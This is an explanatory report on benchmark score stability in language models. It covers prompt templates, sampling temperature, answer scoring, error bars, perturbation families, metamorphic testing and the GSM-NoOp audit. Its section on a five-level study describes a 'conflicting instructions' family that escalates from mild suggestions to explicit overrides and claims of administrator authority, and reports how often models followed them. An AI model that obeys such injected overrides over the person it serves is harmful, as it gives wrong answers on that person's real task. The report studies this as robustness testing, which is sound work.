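# Stability of Language Model Benchmark Scores Under Stated Changes to the Input

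## What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers and developers use to measure and compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An item is one question together with its reference answer. The model answers every item, and a scorer, which can be a rule, a program or a second model, marks each answer correct or incorrect. The model's score, or accuracy, is the share of its answers marked correct.

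A benchmark score usually comes from a single wording of each item. In a stability test, the testers change the wording, format or context of the items in ways they state in advance, then check whether the score, the individual answers and the ranking of models stay the same. To interpret the result, readers need some idea of how a score is produced and how much it would vary if the testers repeated the benchmark without changing anything.

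### From a question to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reproduces one of its questions, about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The question has four options, and the correct one is A, transporter proteins called GLUT4.

Testing software places each item in a prompt template before giving it to the model. The template is the standard text that surrounds every item, and it includes an instruction, labels for the options and often a request to state the answer in a particular form. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the templates that four software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. All four templates are different, and the glucose item would fit into any of them.

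| Library | Position of the instruction | Request to think step by step | Option labels | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | before and after the question | yes | (A) | 0.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | before the question | yes | A) | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | after the options | no | (A) | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | before the question | no | A) | 0.5 |

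The model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token. The temperature T, listed in the last column of the table, controls the draw. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, so a lower T concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

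The scorer now has to turn the response into a 0 or a 1. This is easy if the response to the glucose item ends with "the answer is A", but many responses are less clear. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a scorer with two stages. The first uses a series of text patterns to search the response for phrases like "the answer is A". In the second, another language model reads the question and the response to identify the letter chosen. If the second stage produces a letter, the scorer uses that letter, even if the first stage found a different one.

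Other scorers use only patterns, so they need a fallback rule for outputs that no pattern matches. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard code for MMLU-Pro, a relative of MMLU with up to ten options, falls back on a stray letter between A and J. How often a scorer needs its fallback depends on the model. In *ABCD*'s tests, the first pattern succeeded on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. In an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), one extraction rule took an answer from the model's preliminary reasoning and missed the final answer, which a different rule found in the same output.

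Once every item has been scored 0 or 1, the software averages the scores. The benchmark supplies the items and reference answers, while whoever runs the test supplies the template, the temperature and the scorer. Each item's writer could also have worded it in many other ways.

These choices can matter a great deal. Hugging Face's post dates from the period of the first LLaMA models, and its authors wrote it because their leaderboard gave those models much lower MMLU scores than Meta had published. They ran three implementations of the benchmark on the same models. The prompts differed only in details such as the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring differed more:

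- The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else entirely.
- HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite, looked at the text the model would actually write, so that an irrelevant word scored zero.
- The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original code, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. EleutherAI has since changed its code, and a gap this large between two runs of the same multiple-choice benchmark would now be surprising. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI concluded that the prompt typically has a small effect on modern reasoning models' scores on simple benchmarks. The surrounding software matters more for agents,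 which use tools to work through a task. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing that software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

### Repeated answers and the standard error

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model can get the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. Most services still return varying answers when the temperature is set to 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Each order rounds slightly differently, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Testers also cannot always set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists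 the setting as one that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* has the same entry for that model.

Another reason to leave the temperature alone is that lowering it can make runs agree without making the score more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, so a score's uncertainty comes from both the draw of items and the draw of answers. Miller's example is a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the variance from sampling a single answer is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. This removes the sampling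 variance but raises the variance between items to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

Asking each item several times works better. When each item is asked K times and scored by its average, the variance in Miller's example is 1/12 + 1/(6K), so asking four times instead of once cuts it from 1/4 to 1/8. Each additional answer reduces the variance by less, and the variance cannot fall below the 1/12 that comes from the choice of items. The K answers to one item are not independent, so an analyst who pools all the answers as if they were will get error bars that are too narrow.

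The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a score typically misses the accuracy the model would have over the whole population of questions. For n items, each with a single answer scored 0 or 1, and an accuracy of p, Miller gives it as

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 77.5% to 82.5%. On the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is why Epoch AI could not distinguish its range of 74% to 80% from noise. A test that small could also miss a real effect of a few points. The formula assumes that the items are independent. Miller found that the true standard error could be three times as large when several questions are about the same passage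 of text.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. For the fixed set, only the variation in the model's answers matters, so the simple formula gives an interval that is too wide. Most people who quote a score want to make a claim about the wider range, where the uncertainty also depends on which questions were drawn.

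Neither version covers the choice of wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write the result on item i as θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i, where θ_i is the model's accuracy on the item averaged over all natural ways of phrasing it, s(x_i) is the effect of the phrasing x_i the benchmark uses, and ε_i is random error. Adding items reduces the error due to chance, but it may not reduce the phrasing effect. The writers of a benchmark tend to phrase their items alike, so the effects can shift the average in one direction.

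Jo and Wilson compared seven small open models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their average scores over reworded versions. The two scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, by up to 15 points, and the original wording gave some models higher scores and others lower ones. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the size of the difference may not carry over to the strongest systems, although they also found a systematic difference in GPT-4.1.

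### Two kinds of reliability

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) applies two terms from psychological testing to language models. Test-retest reliability is the stability of scores when the same test is repeated on the same subject. For a language model, this means running the identical prompts again with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across different versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. For a language model, a parallel form contains the same items reworded or with the options relabeled.

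Retesting a model is cleaner than retesting a person because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, whereas a model can answer the same question afresh any number of times. The spread of those answers gives the noise floor, which is the apparent instability that random sampling alone would produce.

Consistent answers on a retest do not guarantee consistent answers on parallel forms. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that testing at temperature 0 leaves the effect of wording unexamined. A model could give the same answer to the glucose item a hundred times and a different one when the labels change from letters to numbers. Neither kind of reliability shows that a test measures what it is named for. Lin compares this to a clinical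 thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time.

Evidence that parallel forms can disagree predates today's chatbots. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) tested four early models, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo, on test sets altered with typing errors and word changes. Inserting stray characters lowered RoBERTa's score on a question-classification task from 93.1 to 79.2. Sclar and colleagues (2023) then devised a way to measure the full range of scores across prompt formats, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) showed that rephrasing instructions could reorder a leaderboard. Jo and Wilson build on both. The effect persists in today's much stronger models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that the most damaging word-level change, such as typos or altered spacing, lowered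 Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3%.

### A fall from 90% to 84%

Suppose that a model answers 90% of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly. Testers reword every item, intending to keep the meaning, and run the model again. It now gets 84%. The first figure is the clean score and the second the perturbed score, and the question is what the six points between them show about the model. There are five candidate explanations:

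- Chance. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores of this size is about 1.5 points, so a fall of six is unlikely to be luck. On a benchmark of 198 items it would be about 3.4 points, and the same fall could easily be noise. Comparing the results item by item usually gives a sharper answer, since the same items serve both times.
- A changed meaning. Some rewordings may have dropped a detail that the answer depends on, or made a second option defensible. The model's "wrong" answer may then be a reasonable one, and the 84% is partly a measure of the testers' editing.
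- A scoring error. The new wording may lead the model to state its answers in a form that the scorer misreads, while the answers themselves are as good as before.
- Fragility. The model may lose performance whenever the input changes, including on questions it has never met. The 90% would then be accurate for the original wording and too high for people who phrase things their own way.
- Overfitting. The model's training or selection may have fitted it to this benchmark's own items, so that the 90% exceeds what it would get on new items of the same kind.

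More than one of these may apply. The fall is a net loss of 60 correct answers, of which 20 could come from faulty rewordings, 10 from the scorer and 30 from the model.

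## Which changes to a question should leave the answer unchanged

When a score falls from 90% to 84% after rewording, some of the lost answers may come from rewordings that changed the question. Testers can only recognize these faults if they have decided what counts as a sound change. A declared perturbation family is a set of changes that testers fix and describe before the test. The description has five parts:

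- Transformation: what the testers do to each item, such as swapping two neighboring letters in a word.
- Severity: how much of it they do, such as one word in twenty or one word in five.
- Expected relation: how the correct answer to the changed item relates to the correct answer to the original. After a few swapped letters, the two should be the same.
- Admission rule: what a changed item must satisfy to enter the test, such as keeping every number intact.
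- Check: how the testers find out whether the admitted items satisfy the rule, for example by giving a sample to human readers.

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, write each change as v = (F, u, s, p), where F is a broad family such as surface noise, u is a subtype such as irregular spacing, s is the strength, and p is the position in the prompt (start, end or throughout). They require the changed prompt x⁽ᵛ⁾ to have the same content as the original prompt x, written c(x⁽ᵛ⁾) = c(x). Testers still have to check whether each changed item meets this requirement.

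Two teams that both report adding "typos" may produce different typos. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM software library for altering text that addresses this with a catalog of 68 named changes in 11 groups. The user supplies the text, the name of the change, its settings and a seed, which is a number that fixes the program's random choices. The same inputs then always give the same altered text, except where a language model does the rewriting. The order of changes also affects the result. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

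### Why testers should choose the changes first

A tester who tries enough changes will find one that appears to lower the model's score. Suppose 20 changes have no effect on a model, and each has a 5% chance of producing an apparent drop by luck. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one apparent drop is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 68 changes it is 97%. Results on the same items are usually correlated, which lowers these figures but doesn't remove the problem.

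The number of possible tests also grows quickly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices of prompt, model, sampling settings, retries, answer extraction and metric multiply. For example, five wordings, three temperatures and four extraction rules give 60 versions of one experiment, and a tester could defend any of them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies a researcher who exploits this freedom. Its two tasks, classifying reviews and comparing diets, contain no real effect, and the researcher searches for a prompt setup that makes one appear. The paper proposes registering the setup publicly and then repeating the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. A stability tester could do the same by fixing the family of changes in advance and running it on the next model.

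Testers can legitimately search for the most damaging change if they want to show that one exists. They then need to report how many changes they tried, and readers should not take the worst result as typical.

### Three relations between the old and new answers

The item "A pen costs $3. How much do 4 pens cost?" has the answer $12. If the testers reword it as "What is the price of 4 pens at $3 each?", the answer should still be $12. If they change 4 to 5, the answer should become $15. If they delete the price, the model's answer should be that the question cannot be answered.

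Each of these cases needs its own scoring. If the price is removed from the question and a model still answers $12, its answer is consistent but wrong. This report uses "meaning-preserving change" only for changes that leave the original answer correct and obtainable.

The same edit can change the correct answer in one task but not in another. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) apply one set of language changes to six tasks in *FLUKE*, including sentiment analysis and arithmetic. One of their edits turns "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob". This leaves the list of people named unchanged but reverses the answer to a question about who sued. They therefore update the reference answer where necessary and count a model as robust if its answer stays the same or changes as the reference answer does.

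Software engineers have used relations of this kind for decades. Testing a program normally requires an oracle, a way of telling whether an output is correct, but often none exists. In 1998 Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for such cases. Their report, available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), derives new test cases from ones the program appears to have passed. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with squaring. A number and its negative must have the same square, so a program that returns different squares for them has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value.

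Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the inputs x to a program f satisfy a relation R_i, the outputs should satisfy a relation R_o. One collection contains 191 such relations from 44 papers. Many require the outputs to be equivalent, while others require a difference, an opposite or a stronger result. For example, changing a period to an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger.

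A broken relation shows that something is wrong, but not which answer is at fault. In one example, GPT-4 correctly judged that a statement neither followed from a text nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it judged that the statement did follow. The relation alone could not show that the first judgment was the right one. An intact relation does not prove that the answers are correct either, since both may be wrong in the same way. A benchmark has reference answers, so its testers can check both the relation and the correctness of each answer.

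Metamorphic testing also gives an idea of how often a change that seems valid goes wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and the models broke the expected relation in 18% of them on average. When they examined 937 of these violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. In most of the rest, either the edit had changed the meaning or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

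### Kinds of change

The pen item becomes multiple choice, with the options (A) $7 and (B) $12. The table shows the common kinds of change applied to it and how each can accidentally alter the correct answer.

| Kind of change | Example | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | A pen csots $3. Howmuch do 4 pens cost? | The typo falls in a number or produces another real word |
| Padding | Blank lines or stray quotation marks around the whole item | The marks suggest that the text is a quotation |
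| Added context | The shop opens at nine. A pen costs $3. | The new sentence bears on the question |
| Paraphrase | At $3 a pen, what is the price of 4? | A detail disappears or shifts |
| Option order | (A) $12 (B) $7 | The answer key keeps the old letter |
| Format | The same words laid out as a list or table | The layout itself carried meaning |

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change the correct letter without changing the correct answer. For example, $12 may still be correct but move from B to A. An option such as "both of the above" may also stop making sense when it moves.

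Changes that look trivial to a person can matter to a model because it processes text as tokens. A misspelling can break a familiar word into several rare tokens, and padding shifts the position of every token after it. Tran reports cases where a doubled space or a typo changed a model's answer on a science benchmark from right to wrong, even though the answer options stayed the same and a second model rated the two questions as equivalent.

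Some edits do not preserve a question's meaning even when a reader would not notice them. Tran's catalog includes instructions written in invisible characters, but marks them as out of scope for robustness tests because they add to the task. Lookalike letters are in scope because the text still reads the same and contains no new instruction.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Language models now write most paraphrases for these tests, and the paraphrases vary in quality. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, researchers inspected 50 paraphrases by each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the original meaning in 96% of its paraphrases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so fluency does not show that a paraphrase kept the question's meaning.

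Faulty paraphrases at this rate can cause a large drop in score by themselves. Suppose a model answers 90% of items correctly when the paraphrase preserves the meaning, but its answers match the original key half as often (45%) when the paraphrase changes it. If 62% of the paraphrases preserve the meaning, the model would score about 73% on the paraphrased items, a 17-point drop caused entirely by the faulty paraphrases rather than by fragility in the model.

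Human review is the most direct way to check that a change leaves the answer the same. Otmakhova and colleagues had four people examine each changed item for their classification tasks. The reviewers first rejected items that were not fluent or lacked the intended change, which left 70–90% of the items for most tests. They then chose the correct label without seeing the original one, and an item was removed if they chose an option such as "not sure". This is a stronger check than asking whether two versions mean the same, because reviewers have to solve the changed item rather than approve a familiar answer.

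*Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which concerns questions about images, uses a simpler rule. It keeps an altered question if at least two of three workers agree that its answer is unchanged. If at least two object, the testers use a version supplied by one of the objectors.

A model can also judge the changes, which makes it practical to check far more items. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, had GPT-5.4 grade 196 pairs of clean and altered texts from 1 to 5. A grade of 5 means identical intent, 3 means some detail has become ambiguous, and 1 means the intent is lost. *AgentRobustBench* reports the share of pairs graded 1 or 2 and concludes that the changes preserve intent. But a grade of 3 may already be too low for an item with a single reference answer, because an ambiguous detail can make a second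 answer correct.

Testers should also check the judge that decides whether a changed question is equivalent to the original. Tran included changes meant to alter the content, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled only 15% of them equivalent. It accepted all formatting and padding changes but only 74% of word-level changes, such as typos, synonyms and dropped words. It also rejected many items with an added persona or emotional appeal because it classified them as a different message. Romanou and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators in 94% of cases.

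### A test with five levels of severity

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) combines all five parts of a declared family. It starts from 100 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, and tests four older models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini.

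A language model generated seven types of variants. Six types should leave the answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, longer context and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to say so.

Each family has five levels. In the first five families, the level depends on how much of the text has changed. For conflicting instructions, the levels are, in order, a mild suggestion, a hint at the wrong operation, an explicit override, an authoritative command and a claim to speak as the administrator. The levels of the unanswerable family are five reasons why no answer exists. Golsefid assigned each variant to the level it reached, so a paraphrase requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2.

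Automatic checks admitted 4,473 of 5,673 candidates. One confirmed that the numbers were intact. Another, applied to four of the families, used a language model to judge whether the new text implied the original. This second check catches missing details but not additions that could change the answer. For example, "Tom has five apples, two of them rotten" still implies that Tom has five apples. For added sentences, a model judge therefore had to decide whether the material was irrelevant. Golsefid acknowledges that people have not yet validated a sample of the judgments.

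#### The stability formula

The study gives each test i a weight w_i for the amount of text changed:

w_i = 1 − 2M_i/T_i,

where M_i is the number of matching characters in the original and changed texts and T_i is their combined length. If r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, then

Stability = Σ r_i w_i / Σ w_i.

If a model passes a test with weight 0.1 and fails one with weight 0.4, its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its stability is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The measure therefore gives heavily altered items more influence.

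The formula has two weaknesses. A larger edit is not necessarily harder, since a long harmless sentence changes far more characters than one misleading word. The formula also does not compare the new answer with the old one. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would score 0, so the result is closer to weighted accuracy than to stability as this report uses the word. Each figure in the table is best compared with the model's accuracy on the original problems.

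| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Longer context | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |
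| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.768 |

The first five families had little effect on the two stronger models. GPT-4o mini did much worse with irrelevant sentences and longer context, while Phi-4-mini did worse with typing noise. Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. For conflicting instructions, the collapse point was level 5 for o4-mini and Gemini, level 4 for Phi-4-mini and level 2 for GPT-4o mini.

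It is less clear that a conflicting instruction should leave the answer unchanged. If a user writes a problem and then tells the model to disregard part of it, following the later instruction may be reasonable. The study included changes of this kind if a model judged that the original meaning remained. The low scores show that these instructions change the models' answers, but calling every change an error requires a rule, set beforehand, about which instruction takes priority.

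The worst results came from problems with an impossible premise. The three larger models recognized only 7–8% of them, and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini recognized 47%. All four did far better when information was missing (92–95%) or the problem cited fabricated evidence (78–90%). They recognized 36–74% of problems involving values that nobody could yet know, and 33–67% of those involving made-up entities.

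The prompt for these questions told the model not to invent an answer if the scenario was impossible or information was missing, and to explain why. This makes the failures on impossible premises more striking, and the high scores on missing information may not hold when users give no such instruction. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also graded the responses.

Impossible premises also dominate the study's overall accuracy curve. From the original problems to level 5, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% to 65% and Gemini's from 94% to 46%, but all the impossible-premise questions are at level 5. The drop therefore reflects both more severe changes and a different kind of question, so it is better to look at each family separately.

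All of this evidence comes from one type of problem and from models that newer ones have since surpassed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 14 changes to competition mathematics problems and found that frontier models were resilient, while open-weight reasoning models' average scores fell by up to 55%. Some of the changes, such as ciphers and reversed text, require a model to decode the problem before solving it, so a failure may reflect the decoding alone.

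### GSM-NoOp and the meaning of "irrelevant"

The admission rule is hardest to apply to the family of changes that add irrelevant sentences. The best-known example is GSM-NoOp, which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created in *GSM-Symbolic* from the same 100 problems. They added clauses that looked relevant but, in their view, did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The reference answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

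On questions with an added clause, GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.1%, down from 94.9% on versions with only new names and numbers. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

Researchers reran the GSM-NoOp experiment in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the original items, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write new distracting clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. Benjamin Sturgeon published the audited set on Hugging Face.

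On the unaudited items, the drop in accuracy closely matched the original finding. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 clauses, or 12%, as irrelevant, and on the items with those clauses the models' accuracy fell by 0–2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some accepted clauses were not obviously irrelevant, such as one about a discount that applied only to orders larger than the one in the question. One rejected clause changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which affects the points total.

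Better models cannot explain the whole difference, because in the rerun the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper appeared. The rest of the difference came from the choice of items. The audit may have removed questions with more than one reasonable answer. It may also have removed the most tempting clauses, leaving only those that models easily ignore.

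The rerun cannot fully separate these explanations, because both auditors were language models. Opus 4.6, the other auditor, accepted 36% of the clauses, and the two agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either audit, but the test had only 117 items. At an accuracy of 95%, the simple standard error is about 2 points, so the test can rule out a loss of 30 points but not one of 3. The new clauses may also differ from Apple's.

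Mirzadeh and colleagues have some evidence that the models' errors were not just sensible interpretations of the questions. They showed two small models eight solved problems in which the right solution ignored the added clause. Llama 3 8B did no better afterwards, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the models had merely misunderstood the purpose of the clauses, the examples should have helped. Golsefid's results also show that irrelevant text can cause errors. GPT-4o mini lost about 20 points when a judge had screened the added sentences for irrelevance, while o4-mini and Gemini lost almost nothing.

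Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of "irrelevant". The word can mean that a clause doesn't affect the correct answer, or that the reader has no reason to think the writer meant it to be used. The two are connected in ordinary conversation because listeners expect the details they hear to matter. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be relevant, and Sperber and Wilson's related idea that listeners presume a remark is worth the effort of processing. On either account, someone who mentions the small kiwis seems to have a reason.

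*DIMSUM* (2025), a study of how clauses connect in arithmetic problems, gives a clearer example of irrelevant information from an older dataset. A sentence about somebody's shoe size is unrelated to anything else in the story, so a reader can tell from the text alone that it is irrelevant. The kiwi clause, by contrast, refers directly to Sunday's harvest, and the word "but" suggests that it qualifies the number.

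The published GSM-NoOp items differ in how clearly the added detail leaves the answer unchanged. One problem asks for a total number of kiwis and mentions that some are small. Small kiwis still count, so 190 remains the best answer, although the wording hints at a different one. Another problem gives the current prices of school supplies, says they were 10% cheaper last year and asks what Liam should pay now. The total is $291, and o1-preview's answer of $261.90 is wrong on any reasonable reading.

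A third problem is less convincing. The question is how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The reference answer is $60, which leaves out the donation. But the condition is part of the question, so a reader could compare only the food that remains and get $39, as o1-preview and o1-mini did. This item should not count as evidence of fragility.

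A usable rule is to admit a changed item only if every reasonable reading of the complete item leads to the original answer. Checking that the original answer is correct with the added clause deleted is not enough, because the clause may have changed what the question asks.

Testers can satisfy part of this rule through the way they generate problems. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) generates each problem from a graph of quantities and takes the distracting quantities from parts of the graph that the solution does not use. They therefore cannot affect the calculation, though the wording could still suggest a connection. For a problem that needs two operations, up to two extra quantities count as light distraction and five or more as hard.

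When clauses are written in ordinary language, people who have not seen the original problem can solve the changed one, as Otmakhova and colleagues' reviewers did. The same procedure could settle the dispute over the clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected. If human solvers also split between two answers, the items were ambiguous, whereas if nearly all gave the reference answer, the audit removed real mistakes by the models.

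## Measuring stability in averages and in single answers

Once the changed items have passed their checks, the testers run the model on every version and record 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The results form a table with one row per item and one column per wording. In the example below, A is the original wording, and B and C are rewordings.

| Item | A | B | C | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
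| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

The model scores 50% with each wording, but its results on two of the four items change. It answers item 2 correctly only with wording A and item 3 correctly only with wording B, so the two changes cancel out in the average.

Testers can summarize such a table in several ways:

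| Measure | Calculation | Result here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | Clean score minus the average perturbed score | 0 | How much does a typical change cost? |
| Worst-case drop | Clean score minus the lowest perturbed score | 0 | How much does the most damaging tested change cost? |
| Range | Highest score minus lowest, including the original | 0 | How far does the score depend on which version the testers use? |
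| Flip rate | Share of items whose result differs from the original | 50% for B, 0% for C | How many single results depend on the wording? |
| Share correct in every version | Share of rows without a 0 | 25% | How many items does the model solve however the testers put them? |

As testers add versions, the last measure can only fall and the range can only grow, so neither can be compared between tests with different numbers of versions.

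A drop is the share of items lost minus the share gained, and the flip rate is their sum. When a score falls from 90% to 84% on 1,000 items, the model may have lost 60 items and gained none, or lost 110 and gained 50. The drop is 6 points in both cases, but the flip rate is 6% in the first and 16% in the second. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses the counts of items lost and gained.

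*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately reports the share of originally correct answers that become wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. If a model originally answered 900 of 1,000 items correctly, then lost 110 of those and gained 50 others, the rates would be 12% (110 of 900) and 50% (50 of 100). The second rate is so high because few answers were originally wrong.

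A model can also switch from one wrong answer to another and score 0 both times. To detect this, testers have to compare the answers, not just the scores. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures agreement as the share of a question's paraphrases that receive the most common answer. If five paraphrases receive the answers A, A, A, C and D, the agreement is 3/5. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an agreement of 1, so this measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

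### Dividing the variance between items and wordings

The variance of the results in the table can be divided into a part due to the items and a part due to the wording. Write Y for a single result, i for the item and j for the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_i(E_j[Y]) + E_i[Var_j(Y)].

The total variance of zeros and ones with average p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. The between-item part is the variance of the row averages (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0), or 0.139. It arises because some items are harder for the model than others. The within-item part is the average of the variances inside each row. These are 0 for items 1 and 4 and 2/9 for items 2 and 3, so the average is 0.111. The two parts add up to 0.25, so differences between wordings of the same item account for 44% of the variance (0.111/0.25).

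The calculation would give the same 44% if A, B and C were three runs of the identical prompt, so it doesn't show that the wording caused 44% of the variance. Wang uses the same formula for that case, with repeated answers in place of rewordings. The testers therefore need to know how much the results would vary if they changed nothing.

### How much would change anyway

If a model solves an item 70% of the time, two identical runs will give different results on that item 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. You can't tell from the score how common such items are. A model that scores 70% on 100 items might always solve the same 70 and never solve the others, so no results would change between identical runs. Or it might have a 70% chance of solving each item, so the results for about 42 items would change.

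Random variation between runs also produces a range of scores, even when the input stays the same. If repeated scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, two identical runs will differ by 1.1 points on average, and the best and worst of ten will differ by about 3.1. Testers who run ten wordings once each and find a range of 3 points would probably have found a similar range by running the original wording ten times.

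Asking each question several times and averaging the results makes smaller score differences detectable. Wang compared models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that the noise from sampling answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analyst treats their results as separate samples. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Testers can expect a similar benefit when they compare a benchmark with its reworded version.

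*Hallucinations Live in Variance* avoids sampling noise by testing at temperature 0. Commercial services may still return different answers to the same prompt at this setting, and it exaggerates small effects. If a change to the input lowers the probability of the right answer from 51% to 49%, the score drops from 1 to 0, whereas repeated sampling would show a drop of 2 percentage points.

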